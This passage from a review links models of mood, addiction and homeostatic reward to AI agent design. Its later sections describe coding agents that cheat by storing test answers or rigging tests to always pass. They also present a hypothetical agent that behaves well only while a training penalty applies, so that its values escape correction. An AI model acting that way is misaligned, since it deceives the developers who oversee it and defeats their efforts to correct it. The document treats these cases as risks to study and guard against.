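Eldar and colleagues propose that mood represents momentum, the direction in which rewards are changing overall. In the first section's example, rain made many trees fruitful at once, and a good mood helped the animal's estimates catch up. The researchers add that rewards often keep moving in one direction, as when fruit becomes more plentiful through the spring. An ordinary learner's estimates lag behind such a trend. If the reward rises steadily and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate ends up behind by ten trials' worth of growth. A good mood would narrow this gap too.

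Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, set out the equations for this kind of learner. With h added here for the running average of surprises, they are:

perceived reward = r·γ^μ

Q ← Q + α(r·γ^μ − Q)

h ← h + η(r − Q − h), with μ = tanh(h)

Q is the estimated value of an option, α is the learning rate, and η is the rate at which mood changes. Both updates use the value of Q from before the trial. The function tanh keeps the mood μ between −1 and 1. The number γ sets how mood affects perceived reward (it is not the discount factor of earlier sections). If γ is 1, mood has no effect. If γ is 2, the best possible mood doubles a reward and the worst possible mood halves it. If γ is below 1, rewards seem smaller in a good mood.

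For example, let γ = 2, α = 0.1 and η = 0.2, and let every reward be 1. Both the estimate and the mood start at zero. The last column shows a learner with the same learning rate and no mood:

| Trial | Mood before reward | Perceived reward | Estimate after trial, with mood | Estimate after trial, without mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.205 | 0.190 |
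| 3 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.310 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.33 | 0.411 | 0.344 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.507 | 0.410 |

The estimate of the learner with mood reaches the true value of 1 on trial 16, when the other learner's estimate is 0.81. It then overshoots by about 3% and settles back, because the learner's mood returns to zero once the rewards stop being surprising.

A higher learning rate could do everything mood has done so far. A learner without mood and with a learning rate of about 0.13 would also reach 0.507 after five trials. The advantage of mood is that surprises from one option affect learning about others. Suppose the animal visits five different trees once each, expects nothing from any of them, and finds a reward of 1 every time. Without mood, its estimate for each tree becomes 0.1. With mood, the first four surprises make the fifth reward seem like 1.44, so the estimate for the fifth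 tree becomes 0.144. If the trees had changed independently, some improving and some getting worse, the surprises would mostly have cancelled out and the animal would have learned at nearly its normal speed.

This also explains the mistake in the wheel experiments. In nature, one big piece of luck often signals more to come, because success in finding food, gaining status and learning skills tends to go together. Eldar and colleagues accept that mood will mislead an animal when nothing connects the events. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments so far show more clearly how mood misleads than how it helps. A direct test would make many rewards rise and fall together and check whether people with a stronger mood bias adapt faster.

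Lavín and colleagues fitted versions of this model to the choices of 22 people in a task where the odds reversed halfway through. They concluded that a low mood reduces confidence and leads to more exploration. But they calculated mood from people's choices and rewards instead of asking them how they felt, so the result depends on the model being right.

### How the loop runs away

In the equations above, mood responds to the surprise in the actual reward, r − Q. Eldar and colleagues describe a more direct feedback loop, in which a good mood makes a reward seem better, which increases the surprise and improves the mood further. To model this, we can replace r − Q in the mood equation with r·γ^μ − Q, the surprise in the perceived reward.

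With rewards of 1 and the settings in the table, the learner's estimate still settles at the right value. But if every reward is 10, the estimate keeps swinging between about 6 and 19. In a good mood, a reward of 10 can feel like nearly 20, and the learner comes to expect that much. Once it does, the surprises stop, its mood fades, and a reward of 10 becomes a large disappointment. Its mood then collapses, and it comes to expect too little, until a reward of 10 is a pleasant surprise again. If mood instead follows the real reward, the estimate overshoots to about 13 and then settles at 10.

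The same reward can be recorded as 10 or as 1 depending on the units, as with ten dimes and one dollar. An engineer who changes only the units could therefore make a stable learner unstable.

Eldar and Niv found a similar cycle in their own simulations. With a constant reward of 10 and both rates set to 0.1, mood and expectations went up and down when γ was only 1.2, meaning the best mood made rewards seem 20% larger. Without mood bias, expectations settled at 10. The cycle needed an initial surprise to start, so a learner that already expected exactly 10 stayed stable.

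They suggest that a loop like this could cause the mood swings of bipolar disorder. But real mood cycles usually take months, whereas the participants' mood had mostly recovered from the draw by the third slot-machine game. The simulations show that the loop can produce cycles, but not that it does so in patients.

### Mood about one's own choices

If rain improves every tree, the animal's mood improves under the momentum theory whichever tree it picks. Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv proposed a different model, in which mood is a running average of advantage. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would get on average from its usual behaviour in the same situation:

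advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. An animal that can see fruit on every tree gains no advantage from choosing a tree that is as good as the rest. When it can't see the alternatives, it has to judge by its prediction errors, and the two models then make similar predictions.

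Suppose a person chooses the left picture and wins $2, then sees that the right picture would have lost $2. If the person picks left 90% of the time, the average result of their usual behaviour is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = $1.60, so the advantage is $0.40. If they pick left 10% of the time, the average is −$1.60 and the advantage is $3.60. The model therefore predicts that people feel better about a win, and worse about a loss, when it comes from an unusual choice.

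Bennett and colleagues argue that an agent could use this kind of mood to speed up changes in its behaviour, much as engineers speed up neural network training by continuing in the direction of recent changes. For an engineer, the main attraction is that advantage separates good decisions from easy conditions. Under the momentum theory, a coding agent that gets ten easy tasks in a row would be in a good mood whether or not it made good decisions.

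Parr and colleagues tested these ideas against each other. In their first study, people rated how they felt in general. Prediction errors of various kinds, including Bennett's, accounted for about 50% of the pattern in the ratings, comparison with the option the person didn't choose for about 24%, and the reward itself for about 18%. In the second study, 191 people won or lost $2 at a time and rated how each choice or result made them feel. Reward accounted for about 71%, prediction errors for 4% and comparison for 9%. All three mattered in both studies, but their importance depended heavily on the task and the wording of the question. This is a reason not to treat the weights in any one happiness equation as facts about the human mind.

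Their third study tested whether people learn from how a result makes them feel, apart from how much money it brings. On each trial, 421 people saw an amount between −$2 and $2 in a box and then chose between two pictures. Half the time they received the amount in the box, and half the time the result of their picture, a gain or loss of at most 5 cents. The amount in the box was unrelated to the pictures, but a person who gets 5 cents after hoping for $2 feels worse than one who gets 5 cents after fearing a $2 loss.

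People were less likely to choose a picture again if it had paid out when the box amount was high. In the study's model, the feelings linked to a picture had a larger effect on choices than the money linked to it (0.51 against 0.29 on the same scale). A model that learned only from money could not reproduce the effect of the box amount.

A sceptic could reply that people judge each result against the amount in the box, and that this judgement causes both the feeling and the later choice. Parr and colleagues answer that such a judgement is part of what an emotion is. This may be a reasonable definition, but the experiment then cannot show that the felt part of the emotion affects the later choice. Either way, the result matters to an engineer, because people who reward themselves with a comparison blame the picture for a disappointment it did not cause. The pictures in this study all had the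 same odds, so the mistake lost nobody any money, but it could in a task where the odds differ.

### Bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety

If a strong effect of mood on perceived reward causes mood swings, the effect should be stronger in people with bipolar disorder than in others. Moningka and Mason (2024), in *Misperceiving Momentum*, looked for this difference in brain scans of 21 people with bipolar disorder, who were not in a manic or depressive episode, and 21 people without the disorder. Participants bet on a roulette wheel with a 25% or 75% chance of winning £3 or £9. For each result, the researchers calculated one prediction error from the actual reward and another from the reward as biased by recent luck.

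Activity in the striatum followed the ordinary prediction error in both groups. It also followed the biased one in people with bipolar disorder, but not detectably in the others. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in a direct comparison (P = 0.075), so this pattern is not clear support for the theory. The connection between the striatum and the anterior insula, a region whose activity followed recent luck, did differ between the groups, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Participants did not rate their mood during the task, and most of the patients were taking medication. The study justifies a larger one, but it is too weak to show that the loop causes bipolar disorder.

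Eldar and colleagues describe two ways that depression could arise. One is the downward half of the loop, in which a bad mood makes results seem worse and so causes more disappointment. The other is learning too little from bad news. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0. A learner with a learning rate of 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones will settle at an estimate of about 1/3, where upward steps of 0.2 × (1 − 1/3) balance downward steps of 0.1 × (1 + 1/3). Because it expects 1/3 but gets 0 on average, its disappointments outweigh its pleasant surprises, and its mood stays low. On this account, a depressed person could have expectations that are too high, the opposite of what we would expect from the downward loop.

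Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, 2026) measured how strongly people's moods respond to prediction errors, using a gambling task and happiness equation like those of Rutledge and colleagues. Because depression and anxiety often occur together, the researchers used questionnaires to split each person's symptoms into general distress, symptoms specific to depression, and symptoms specific to anxiety. The five experiments included 2,043 people, though 901 of them only filled in questionnaires.

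People with more depression-specific symptoms had steadier moods and responded less to prediction errors, both in all three groups of people without a diagnosis and in 116 patients with mood or anxiety disorders. People with more anxiety-specific symptoms had larger mood swings and stronger responses, but this result was much less consistent. It became clear only when the researchers pooled data from 1,026 people without a diagnosis, and it did not appear in the patients. These opposite patterns may explain why earlier studies, which did not separate the two kinds of symptom, found normal responses to prediction errors in depression.

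The effects are also small. Among the patients, depression-specific symptoms had a correlation of −0.22 with the response to prediction errors, so they account for about 5% of the variation in that response. In people without a diagnosis, anxiety accounts for less than 1%. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need 1,226 patients to detect an effect that small reliably, so not finding it in 116 is only weak evidence that it is absent. People with more general distress had a lower baseline mood and were less willing to take risks for gains.

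Wang and colleagues measured only the effect of rewards on mood, so their findings do not test whether mood changes perceived reward. If anything, the findings fit poorly with the idea that depression is a runaway loop, because a mood that responds weakly to surprises should make such a loop less likely to escalate. The muted response may develop only after a long depression, but a study that measures each person once cannot show whether it does.

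### How well researchers can measure any of this

To use these models on patients, or to copy a human mood into a machine, researchers need to know whether the models' estimates are stable. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, had 163 healthy volunteers do one or two of three tasks and repeat them two weeks later. The tasks were a lottery, a general-knowledge quiz, and a set of puzzles with no single right answer, which let the researchers decide in advance when to tell people they were correct. People rated their mood on every trial.

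The table shows the correlation between the two sessions. A value of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same order, and a dash means that the researchers found no reliable correlation:

| Measure | Lottery | Quiz | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mood rating | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Baseline mood in the model | – | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Effect of results on mood | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Forgetting factor | – | 0.22 | 0.21 |
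| Effect of mood on perceived results | – | – | – |

The momentum theory depends on the last row, the effect of mood on how good results seem. Estimates of this effect were not stable between sessions in any task, and their average was close to zero. Good moods appeared to make results seem better for some people and worse for others. The researchers also tested the method on simulated people whose true values they knew. With a realistic amount of noise in the ratings, the correlation between the true and estimated strength of the effect was below 0.4. So the estimates may have changed between sessions because the method is poor, because the effect itself changes from week to week, or both.

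This counts against using this number to diagnose patients. It is weaker evidence against the theory, because mood is supposed to help with learning and people had nothing to learn in these tasks. Also, the model that best fitted the ratings included an effect of mood on perceived results, though the effect had no consistent direction.

Carrillo and colleagues also failed to find that expectations affect mood. Their best model used only the results, even in a lottery much like the original one. They suspect this is because people in their experiment made a separate decision between seeing each result and rating their mood. The phone experiment and the large samples of Wang and colleagues are good reasons to believe that surprise matters in gambling tasks. But if one extra decision is enough to hide the effect, surprise may matter less in daily life, where people make many decisions between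 one event and the next.

A study of ordinary learning also had mixed results. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (2023) compared people's learning with how they felt on different days. In one task, people seemed to learn less from losses when they were happier and more when they were stressed. In a second task, where the better option changed over time, the paper found no link between learning and mood.

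### Building a mood into an agent

The case for an artificial mood rests more on the mathematics than on the human experiments. An agent whose options improve or worsen together can learn faster if surprises from one option affect what it learns about the others. A designer can get most of this benefit without touching the reward. In the example with γ = 2, mood could multiply the learning rate instead:

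Q ← Q + α·γ^|μ|·(r − Q)

After five rewards of 1, the estimate is then about 0.48, compared with 0.507 when mood changes the reward and 0.410 without mood, so the agent keeps about 70% of the gain in speed. With a constant reward, the estimate cannot overshoot as long as the adjusted learning rate stays below 1, because each step covers only part of the distance to the real reward. If rewards are noisy, a higher learning rate still makes the estimate jumpier. A more capable agent could do better by separately estimating how rich its whole environment is. Eldar and colleagues think mood approximates such an estimate.

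A designer who lets mood change the reward should at least base the mood on the real reward, limit how far it can distort the reward, and test the agent again whenever the scale of the reward changes. Even then, the agent may never correct some of its mistakes. If it tries one method after a lucky success and another after a failure, it may prefer the first and never go back to the second. The mood would fade, but the distorted estimates would remain until the agent tried both methods again.

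Mood could also speed up reward hacking. A coding agent that found the answers to its tests would get a run of surprisingly high scores, and with the settings in the table, the fifth point gained this way would count as 1.36. Supervisors who monitored the mood signal but kept it out of training could treat a sudden rise in mood on hard tasks as a reason to check how the agent was passing them.

These experiments are less helpful for long tasks. As in the card game, most rewards arrived within seconds of a choice, and none of the tasks required a plan. During a ten-hour programming job, an agent's mood could come only from changes in its own estimate of how the job is going, so the mood would be no more accurate than that estimate.

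## Addiction and other ways brains exploit their own rewards

Cocaine is rewarding although it does nothing for the user's health or fertility. It resembles the sweet but unnourishing berries described in the first section, but it also acts chemically on dopamine, which signals prediction errors in the brain. Engineers who hope to learn from evolved rewards need to know how well brains resist such shortcuts.

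### Rats that could switch on a reward

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats kept switching it on, although the current gave them no food, warmth or safety. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reports that animals in such experiments even passed up many other rewards. AI researchers now call it "wireheading" when an agent takes control of its own reward signal.

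It is tempting to imagine these rats in a state of bliss, but Redish notes that people in similar studies did not always find the most reinforcing stimulation the most pleasant. (Reinforcing means that it made them more likely to repeat the action.)

*At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit* reports experiments that varied the strength of the electrical stimulation and the amount of work rats had to do to get it. The rats rarely did the work when the stimulation was weak. Cocaine made some of them spend much more time working for weak stimulation, mostly when little work was required. One possible reason is that the rats had learned to value the lever's withdrawal, which happened each time the current came on, and cocaine increased that value.

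These rats weighed the current against the effort needed to get it, much as they would weigh food. That limits the damage when the current is weak or hard to get, but not when it is strong and easy to get, because the rats had no way to tell that the reward came from a wire.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

When an animal comes to expect food, the food itself stops producing a burst of dopamine. Cocaine raises dopamine whether the animal expects it or not. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of addiction on this difference. In the model, the prediction error after taking a drug is

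δ = max{γᵈ(R + V′) − V + D, D}

Here R is the drug's ordinary reward, V and V′ are the estimated values of the situations before and after taking it, and d is the delay between them. D is the extra dopamine that the drug produces chemically. The error is the larger of the two quantities in the braces, so it never falls below D. For natural rewards, Redish uses the ordinary prediction error.

Suppose the drug acts at once and nothing follows it, so the error is the larger of R − V + D and D. Let R = 4, D = 1 and the learning rate be 0.25. On the first use, the error is 4 − 0 + 1 = 5, and the estimate V rises to 1.25. On the second, the error is 4 − 1.25 + 1 = 3.75, and V rises to 2.19. After six uses, V is 4.11, which is more than the drug's ordinary reward of 4. From then on, the error stays at 1, and every use adds 0.25 to V.

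The last column of this table shows what would happen if the drug just added 1 to the reward:

| Uses | Food worth 4 | Drug in Redish's model | Reward of 4 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 3.29 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| 20 | 3.99 | 7.61 | 4.98 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 27.61 | 5.00 |

A larger reward makes the drug attractive, but the value the agent assigns to it levels off at 5. In Redish's model, that value keeps growing because the drug corrupts the error signal that should correct the agent's estimate. By the thirtieth use, the agent values the drug at 10.11 and will tend to choose it over food worth 10, although the drug's ordinary reward is still 4.

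In Redish's own simulations, the ordinary reward was 1 and the extra dopamine only 0.025. The ordinary reward leads the agent to start taking the drug, and the small surge gradually makes it unable to stop. The simulated agents still responded to costs and alternatives, though as costs rose they cut back on natural rewards about twice as steeply as on the drug. Redish thought this sensitivity might explain why treatment programmes that pay people to abstain have some success, and predicted that such payments would work best early on, before the drug's value had grown.

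Redish did not believe value really grows forever. When he made all rewards and drug effects 1% weaker with each use, the values stayed finite and the agents behaved much as before.

### The blocking experiments

The model predicts that a drug will keep raising dopamine after the animal has learned to expect it. Experiments with cocaine support this. *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reports that after long training, cocaine still raises dopamine in rats, as does the cue that predicts it.

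A harder test uses an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, leaving no prediction error to learn from. In Redish's model, a drug always produces an error of at least D, so the rat should learn about the light if the reward is a drug. With the numbers above, the light would gain 0.25 in value at the first pairing with the drug and nothing with food.

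Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler ran this test with cocaine in 2007, and blocking occurred, against the prediction.

*The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) argued that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and can make dopamine neurons fire less, whereas nicotine increases their brief bursts of activity. Keiflin and Janak cite evidence that cocaine also increases bursts in awake rats, which weakens this argument. Jaffe and colleagues gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. In ten daily sessions, a first cue came with the reward for some rats and was unrelated to it for the others. In four more sessions, a second cue came with the reward for every rat.

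The rats could then press one lever that turned on the second cue or another that did nothing. The table shows the share of presses on the first lever, where 0.5 means no preference:

| Reward | First cue already predicted the reward | First cue did not predict the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The first cue blocked learning about the second when the reward was food, but not when it was nicotine. But neither nicotine result was reliably above 0.5. The rats learned little about the second cue even when nothing blocked that learning, so there was little to block.

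Jaffe and colleagues also looked at the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. Their share of presses was 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. For the eight strongest responders to food, the share fell significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. This is weak support for the model, because a real drop can easily miss significance with only seven rats. Redish's 2021 account overstates this support. He writes that most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and only the high responders did not, but Jaffe and colleagues found no blocking in the nicotine group as a whole.

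There is good evidence that an artificial prediction error can drive learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a new cue that they would normally have learned little about, because another cue already predicted the reward (an effect called blocking). Researchers don't yet know how often drugs produce prediction errors that work this way.

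Another experiment tested the claim that every dose adds value. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. In Redish's model, the remaining lever should have gained value with each dose, however small, but the results did not fit this prediction.

### What replaced the simple model

Some of these results make more sense if rats treat cocaine as a homeostatic reward. In a model by Tsibulsky and Norman, rats press the lever to keep the amount of cocaine in the body near a set level, which explains why their rate of pressing changes with the dose. Redish suggests that such models may describe most animals that take drugs, and that his own may describe the minority that become addicted. Most rats, like most people who use drugs, cut back when the drug becomes hard enough to get. But Redish's suggestion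 makes his model harder to refute, unless researchers identify the vulnerable animals before the test.

How much a rat values cocaine also depends on how researchers measure it. In one common test, each dose takes twice as many lever presses as the one before. Rats will press more for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let the same rats choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, the rats reliably chose saccharin. Later work found a subset of rats that chose cocaine. Redish proposes that the results of the two tests differ because repeated pressing relies on habit, while choosing between levers involves planning, and the two systems value cocaine differently.

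Habits may also play a part in human addiction. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes an experiment in which people with cocaine addiction kept responding more often than other people to pictures whose rewards had lost their value. They also did worse on a control task in which the researchers told everyone to ignore those pictures, so part of the problem may be a general difficulty holding back responses.

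Many addicted people say that taking the drug is a bad decision and take it anyway. Redish's original model leaves this out, but Keiflin and Janak describe a model by Keramati and Gutkin that addresses it. The model divides a decision into levels, from the general plan to have a cigarette down to reaching for the packet. In simulations, natural rewards get similar values at every level. Drugs get a much higher value at the level of detailed actions than at the level of plans, so a person can judge smoking a bad idea and still reach for the packet. Some of the patients with brain damage described earlier also knew which decks were bad and still chose from them.

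Researchers at Mount Sinai found that the reward systems of people with chronic cocaine addiction responded unusually weakly to unexpected rewards, which would make it harder for them to learn from experience. Keiflin and Janak report that in rats whose cocaine use had escalated, brief dopamine responses to the drug's cue had shrunk. A persistent prediction error may therefore matter more early in addiction than later.

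Redish now thinks addiction is a symptom with many possible causes. A person's dopamine signal may overvalue the drug, or the person may form habits too quickly, care too little about the future, or believe something false, such as that smoking will make them attractive. This view fits the evidence better than the 2004 model, but it is much harder to test as a whole. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* goes further and suggests that models built on faulty prediction errors may not match what addicted people experience.

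### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it, which most people treat as one thing. Berridge and Robinson gave rats drugs that changed dopamine or opioid signals and watched the rats' faces for signs of pleasure and disgust. Changing dopamine affected how much the rats sought a reward but not their expressions, while changing opioid signals affected the expressions. Wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones.

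Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that drugs make the dopamine systems of vulnerable people lastingly more sensitive, so that these people want the drug more without liking it more. This would explain why someone can crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure, and it fits reports that the most reinforcing brain stimulation was not always the most pleasant.

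Redish had argued that wanting corresponds roughly to the value function, since value guides choice. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add that wanting also depends on the brain's state when the animal meets the cue. In a simplified version, wanting is κV, where V is the learned value and κ is a multiplier set by the animal's current state. If V is 4 and κ goes from 1 to 2, wanting rises from 4 to 8 even though the animal has learned nothing new. A person could therefore estimate a drug's value accurately and still crave it too much.

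A learning agent with a correct reward function and an accurate value function can therefore still choose badly if something distorts the step from value to action. An ordinary agent has no separate measure of liking that could reveal the distortion, so its designers would have to compare how hard it works for an outcome with how much reward the outcome brings.

### Sweet food, contraception and what evolution "wanted"

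Most people's reward problems arise without drugs or electrodes. Sweetness was a good sign of energy for ancestors who ate fruit, but shops now sell large amounts of cheap sugar, as well as sweeteners with no energy. Contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children. Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a drive that served fitness in the environment where it evolved stops doing so in a new one.

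Learning works correctly in both cases, as it does with the sweet berries, and the value of a sweet drink levels off, whereas the value of Redish's drug climbs without limit. When Ahmed's rats turned down cocaine, they chose a lever that gave sweetness without nourishment, so they still picked a reward that was useless for survival.

Natural selection can correct a mismatch, but only over many generations. The contraceptive pill has been on sale since 1960, less than three generations. If people who want children for their own sake have more of them, and this desire is partly inherited, it should slowly become more common.

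Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, draw a general lesson from contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argues that evolution selected only for reproductive success over a very long time, yet produced people who do not have it as their goal. Developers who train an AI hard on one target therefore should not assume that the AI will adopt that target as its goal. It may instead pursue things that accompanied the target during training, even when the two no longer occur together.

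Quintin Pope and others reply that evolution selected genes rather than training brains the way developers train models. The genes set up a brain's inborn rewards and learning rules, and the brain then learned most of what it values from experience. Training a model adjusts the model itself after each batch of examples, which is much more like learning within a lifetime. Learning within a lifetime also gets much more feedback than evolution does. A million years of evolution gives 40,000 rounds of selection, at 25 years per generation. A child who learned from one outcome a minute, 16 hours a day, would get that many corrections in about six weeks.

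The reply is right about the process, and it weakens any estimate of the risk of AI misalignment that uses contraception as evidence. No person ever received fitness as a reward, so people's indifference to it does not show that learners ignore what they are rewarded for. But contraception still shows that a search can produce agents that do well by its measure and then pursue something else when conditions change. This applies most directly when developers search over reward functions, as Singh and colleagues did, because that search, like evolution, selects for performance over an agent's whole life, while the agent does the learning. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect an agent's behaviour and change its reward before the next version.

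If lifetime learning is the better comparison, the relevant question is whether people come to want whatever their inborn rewards favour.

### People who guard against their own rewards

People often avoid things their brains would reward. Many people refuse to try heroin because they expect to enjoy it and don't want to become addicted. Some people who are already addicted take medicine that weakens or spoils the reward. Naltrexone blocks the receptors through which opioids produce pleasure, and disulfiram makes a person feel ill after drinking alcohol.

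The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses these cases in *Reward Function Design*. In his terms, the reward function would score the drug as good, but the value function, which people use to judge plans, scores it as bad, and people act on the value function's score. A person who takes naltrexone goes further and in effect edits the reward function to agree with the value function. Byrnes gives no figures for how common this is.

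People's refusal of addictive drugs can be partly explained without a conflict between value and reward. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 10 now and −2 at each of the next ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses add up to −11.7, so the total is −1.7. A learner that only maximized reward would therefore refuse the drug too, provided it could predict the losses in advance. People can do this because they hear about addiction from others.

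The medicines need a further explanation, since a person who judged each drink correctly could decline it without them. Redish points out that people and animals do not discount the future at a constant rate. Their valuations are closer to r/(1 + kt), where r is the size of the reward, t is the delay and k sets how impatient they are. Suppose k is 1 per hour, and compare a drink worth 4 with a clear head three hours later worth 10. When the drink is available immediately, it is worth 4 and the clear head is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so the person drinks. Five hours earlier, the drink is worth 4/6 = 0.67 and the clear head 10/9 = 1.11, so the person plans to stay sober. Taking disulfiram in the morning makes the evening's choice match the plan. With a constant discount factor, the extra five hours would shrink both values by the same proportion, so the preference would never reverse.

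People who refuse heroin protect their health, their work and the people they love. Someone who has never taken the drug has an estimate of its value that the drug has not distorted. Trying it would be a bad way to learn its value, because the drug corrupts learning.

A programmer who had written the person's reward function would see it differently, and Byrnes asks the reader to take the programmer's position because AI developers are in the same one. Suppose a coding agent has come to value passing tests above all else, and its developers plan to train this out by penalizing any changes to the tests. If the agent can foresee that the training will change what it values, it has the same kind of reason to avoid the training as a person has to avoid heroin. It might leave the tests alone while the penalty applies, so that the training has nothing to correct. The reward function also can't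 correct a plan until the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

The same trait would be welcome in an agent with the right values. An agent that cared about working software might refuse to look at leaked test answers because it expected the resulting reward to teach it to cheat. Byrnes describes the difficulty as a choice between shaping what an agent wants too much and too little. If training continues until the value function fits the reward function very closely, the agent will exploit any mistakes in the reward. If training stops earlier, the agent may resist those mistakes, but it will act on whatever it has learned so far, which may also be wrong. People who avoid drugs show that resistance is possible, but not how to make an agent resist only the rewards its designers would want it to resist.

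### How closely addiction matches reward hacking

Reward hacking in software includes several different faults, and the cases above match some of them better than others:

| In brains | What goes wrong | Closest case in software |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeteners, contraception | The reward arrives without the benefit it used to signal | A program stores the answers to its tests |
| Electrodes | The animal operates the reward signal directly | An agent replaces its tests with code that always reports a pass |
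| Drugs, in Redish's model | The prediction error never falls to zero | A fault in the training code |
| Drugs, in Berridge and Robinson's theory | Wanting grows without liking | No obvious counterpart |

Stored test answers are therefore more like saccharin than cocaine. The agent correctly predicts a high score and gets it, so better learning will not help, and the designer has to change the tests or the reward. In Redish's model, the learner would go wrong even if the reward were exactly right. A programmer could fix that fault by correcting the update rule, which nobody can do for a brain. The fault would become a form of reward hacking only if an agent could tamper with the code that trains it.

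Addiction also harms the addicted person, often by their own judgement, and some seek treatments such as naltrexone, which blunts the reward from alcohol and opioids. A coding agent that cheats on its tests may suffer no loss it could learn from, because the harm falls on whoever uses the program. Developers therefore can't count on the agent to look for a way to curb its own cheating.

AI developers can take little comfort from the fact that only a minority of drug users become addicted. People differ in their genes, histories and circumstances, so a drug may addict one person and leave another unharmed. Copies of an AI model share the same training, so if the model cheats in one training attempt and earns a high score, the resulting update can make every copy more likely to cheat in the same way.

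## Artificial agents built with emotion-like signals

Researchers have given artificial agents simple versions of hunger, fear, stress and curiosity. Some of these agents learn faster or survive longer than ordinary ones, but it is harder to tell whether anything specific to emotion is responsible. The evidence depends partly on whether the signal is part of the reward, adjusts settings such as the learning rate, or changes the agent's priorities among its goals.

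### Hunger and thirst as rewards

The previous section described a model in which rats take just enough cocaine to keep it near a set level. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this kind of regulation into a general rule for reward. An animal has several internal quantities, such as food and water, and each has a set point. The animal's drive is its distance from all the set points together:

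D = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of a quantity and hᵢ\* is its set point. The numbers m and n control how heavily large shortfalls count. If both are 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose food and water both have a set point of 10, and an animal has 4 units of food and 7 of water. It is short by 6 and 3, so D = √(36 + 9) = 6.71. Each meal adds 3 units of food and each drink adds 3 of water:

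| Action | Food | Water | Distance afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First meal | 7 | 7 | 4.24 | 2.47 |
| Second meal | 10 | 7 | 3.00 | 1.24 |
| Third meal | 13 | 7 | 4.24 | −1.24 |
| A drink instead of the third meal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.00 |

The second meal is worth half as much as the first, and the third does harm. Extra food can't make up for missing water, so the animal has to drink. Thirst also makes food less rewarding. If the animal had started with 2 units of water instead of 7, the reward for the first meal would have been only 1.46.

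With a reward of 1 per unit of food, 100 meals of 3 units each would earn an animal 300, and it would have no reason to stop eating. Under Keramati and Gutkin's rule, its total reward can never exceed 6.71, its starting distance from the set point. If it gets hungry again, it loses reward, and the next meal only restores what it lost. Likewise, an AI agent with a set point of 20 useful tests would gain nothing by writing 2,000.

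But such an agent would also earn a reward for deleting five tests if it found 25, because the rule penalizes a surplus as much as a shortfall. Penalizing only shortfalls avoids this, but then nothing discourages a harmful surplus, so the designer has to decide for each quantity whether too much of it does harm.

The rule also depends on discounting. Without it, homeostatic reward is a potential-based bonus, as described earlier, and the total depends only on where the animal starts and ends. The animal could go hungry for a week, eat at the end and lose no reward overall. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of distances lowest. Suppose an animal moves 5 units away from its set point and returns ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, it loses 5 at once and regains only 0.9¹⁰ × 5 = 1.74, a net loss of 3.26. With γ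 = 0.999, the net loss is about 0.05. Agents built for long tasks usually need a γ close to 1, so they have little reason to correct a problem soon.

Homeostatic reward can teach an agent to act before a need arises, which would be useful on long tasks. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature almost disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents with homeostatic reward learned the same response.

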